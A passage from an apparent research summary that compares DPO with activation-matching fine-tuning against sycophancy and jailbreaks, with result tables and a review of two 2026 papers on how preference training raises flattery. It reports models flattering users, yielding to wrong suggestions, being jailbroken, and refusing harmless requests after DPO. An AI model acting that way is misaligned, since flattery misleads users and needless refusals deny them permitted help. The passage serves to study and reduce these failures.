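| Wrong suggestions from users resisted | 67.0% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.9% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded (ClearHarm) | 71.7% | 6.8% | 42.3% | 10.6% |
| Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered (WildJailbreak) | 96.4% | 81.7% | 96.7% | 87.5% |

Matching activations reduced flattery more than DPO did in four of the five models, while DPO did better on the smallest Gemma model. DPO made flattery worse on Gemini, where the share of wrong suggestions resisted fell from 86% to 73%. But imitation worked about as well as matching activations, although Irpan and colleagues had expected matching activations either to fail or to do much better. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from using the model's own uninfluenced behaviour as the target.

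DPO was far more effective against jailbreaks than matching activations, but it also made the models refuse many more harmless requests. Matching activations caused almost no extra refusals on average, though many jailbreaks still worked. Which method is better depends on how a developer weighs successful jailbreaks against refusals of harmless requests.

The flattery results are easy to trust because the questions were multiple choice and needed no judge. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the jailbreak tests, including tests of its own fine-tuned versions. On a sample chosen to include difficult cases, the researchers agreed with its verdicts on unsafe answers 91% of the time and on refusals 79%. The experiment used activations as a target to copy, so it doesn't show whether a feature reward would also beat DPO.

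The method also assumes that the model behaves well on the plain prompt. If it doesn't, the training makes it consistently wrong.

### How much flattery comes from preference labels?

Replacing preference labels can remove only the flattery those labels cause, which may be a small part of the total. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured flattery after each stage of training in three open models. On one measure, preference training reduced flattery in SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 and raised it by 3.3 percentage points in Olmo 3. On another, it raised flattery by 7.2 points in Tülu 3 and 2.2 in Olmo 3. Olmo 3's largest increase on the second measure, 11.7 points, came from the final stage, which used reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. So rewards that leave little room for a labeller's bias can also make a model more flattering.

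*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes more of the flattery to preference training. When the researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 only on the preferred answers in its preference data, flattery rose by less than half as much as it did with DPO. All six methods they tried that contrast good answers with bad ones raised it at least as much as the original DPO training. This suggests that much of the increase comes from the contrast between the two answers, and that the preferred answers needn't be especially flattering. The two papers measure flattery differently, so both results may be right.

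The second paper also tried to solve the problem with activations, using a probe to find the training examples that seemed most responsible and removing up to 60,000 of them. This had only a weak effect on flattery, although the same technique worked well against other unwanted behaviours.
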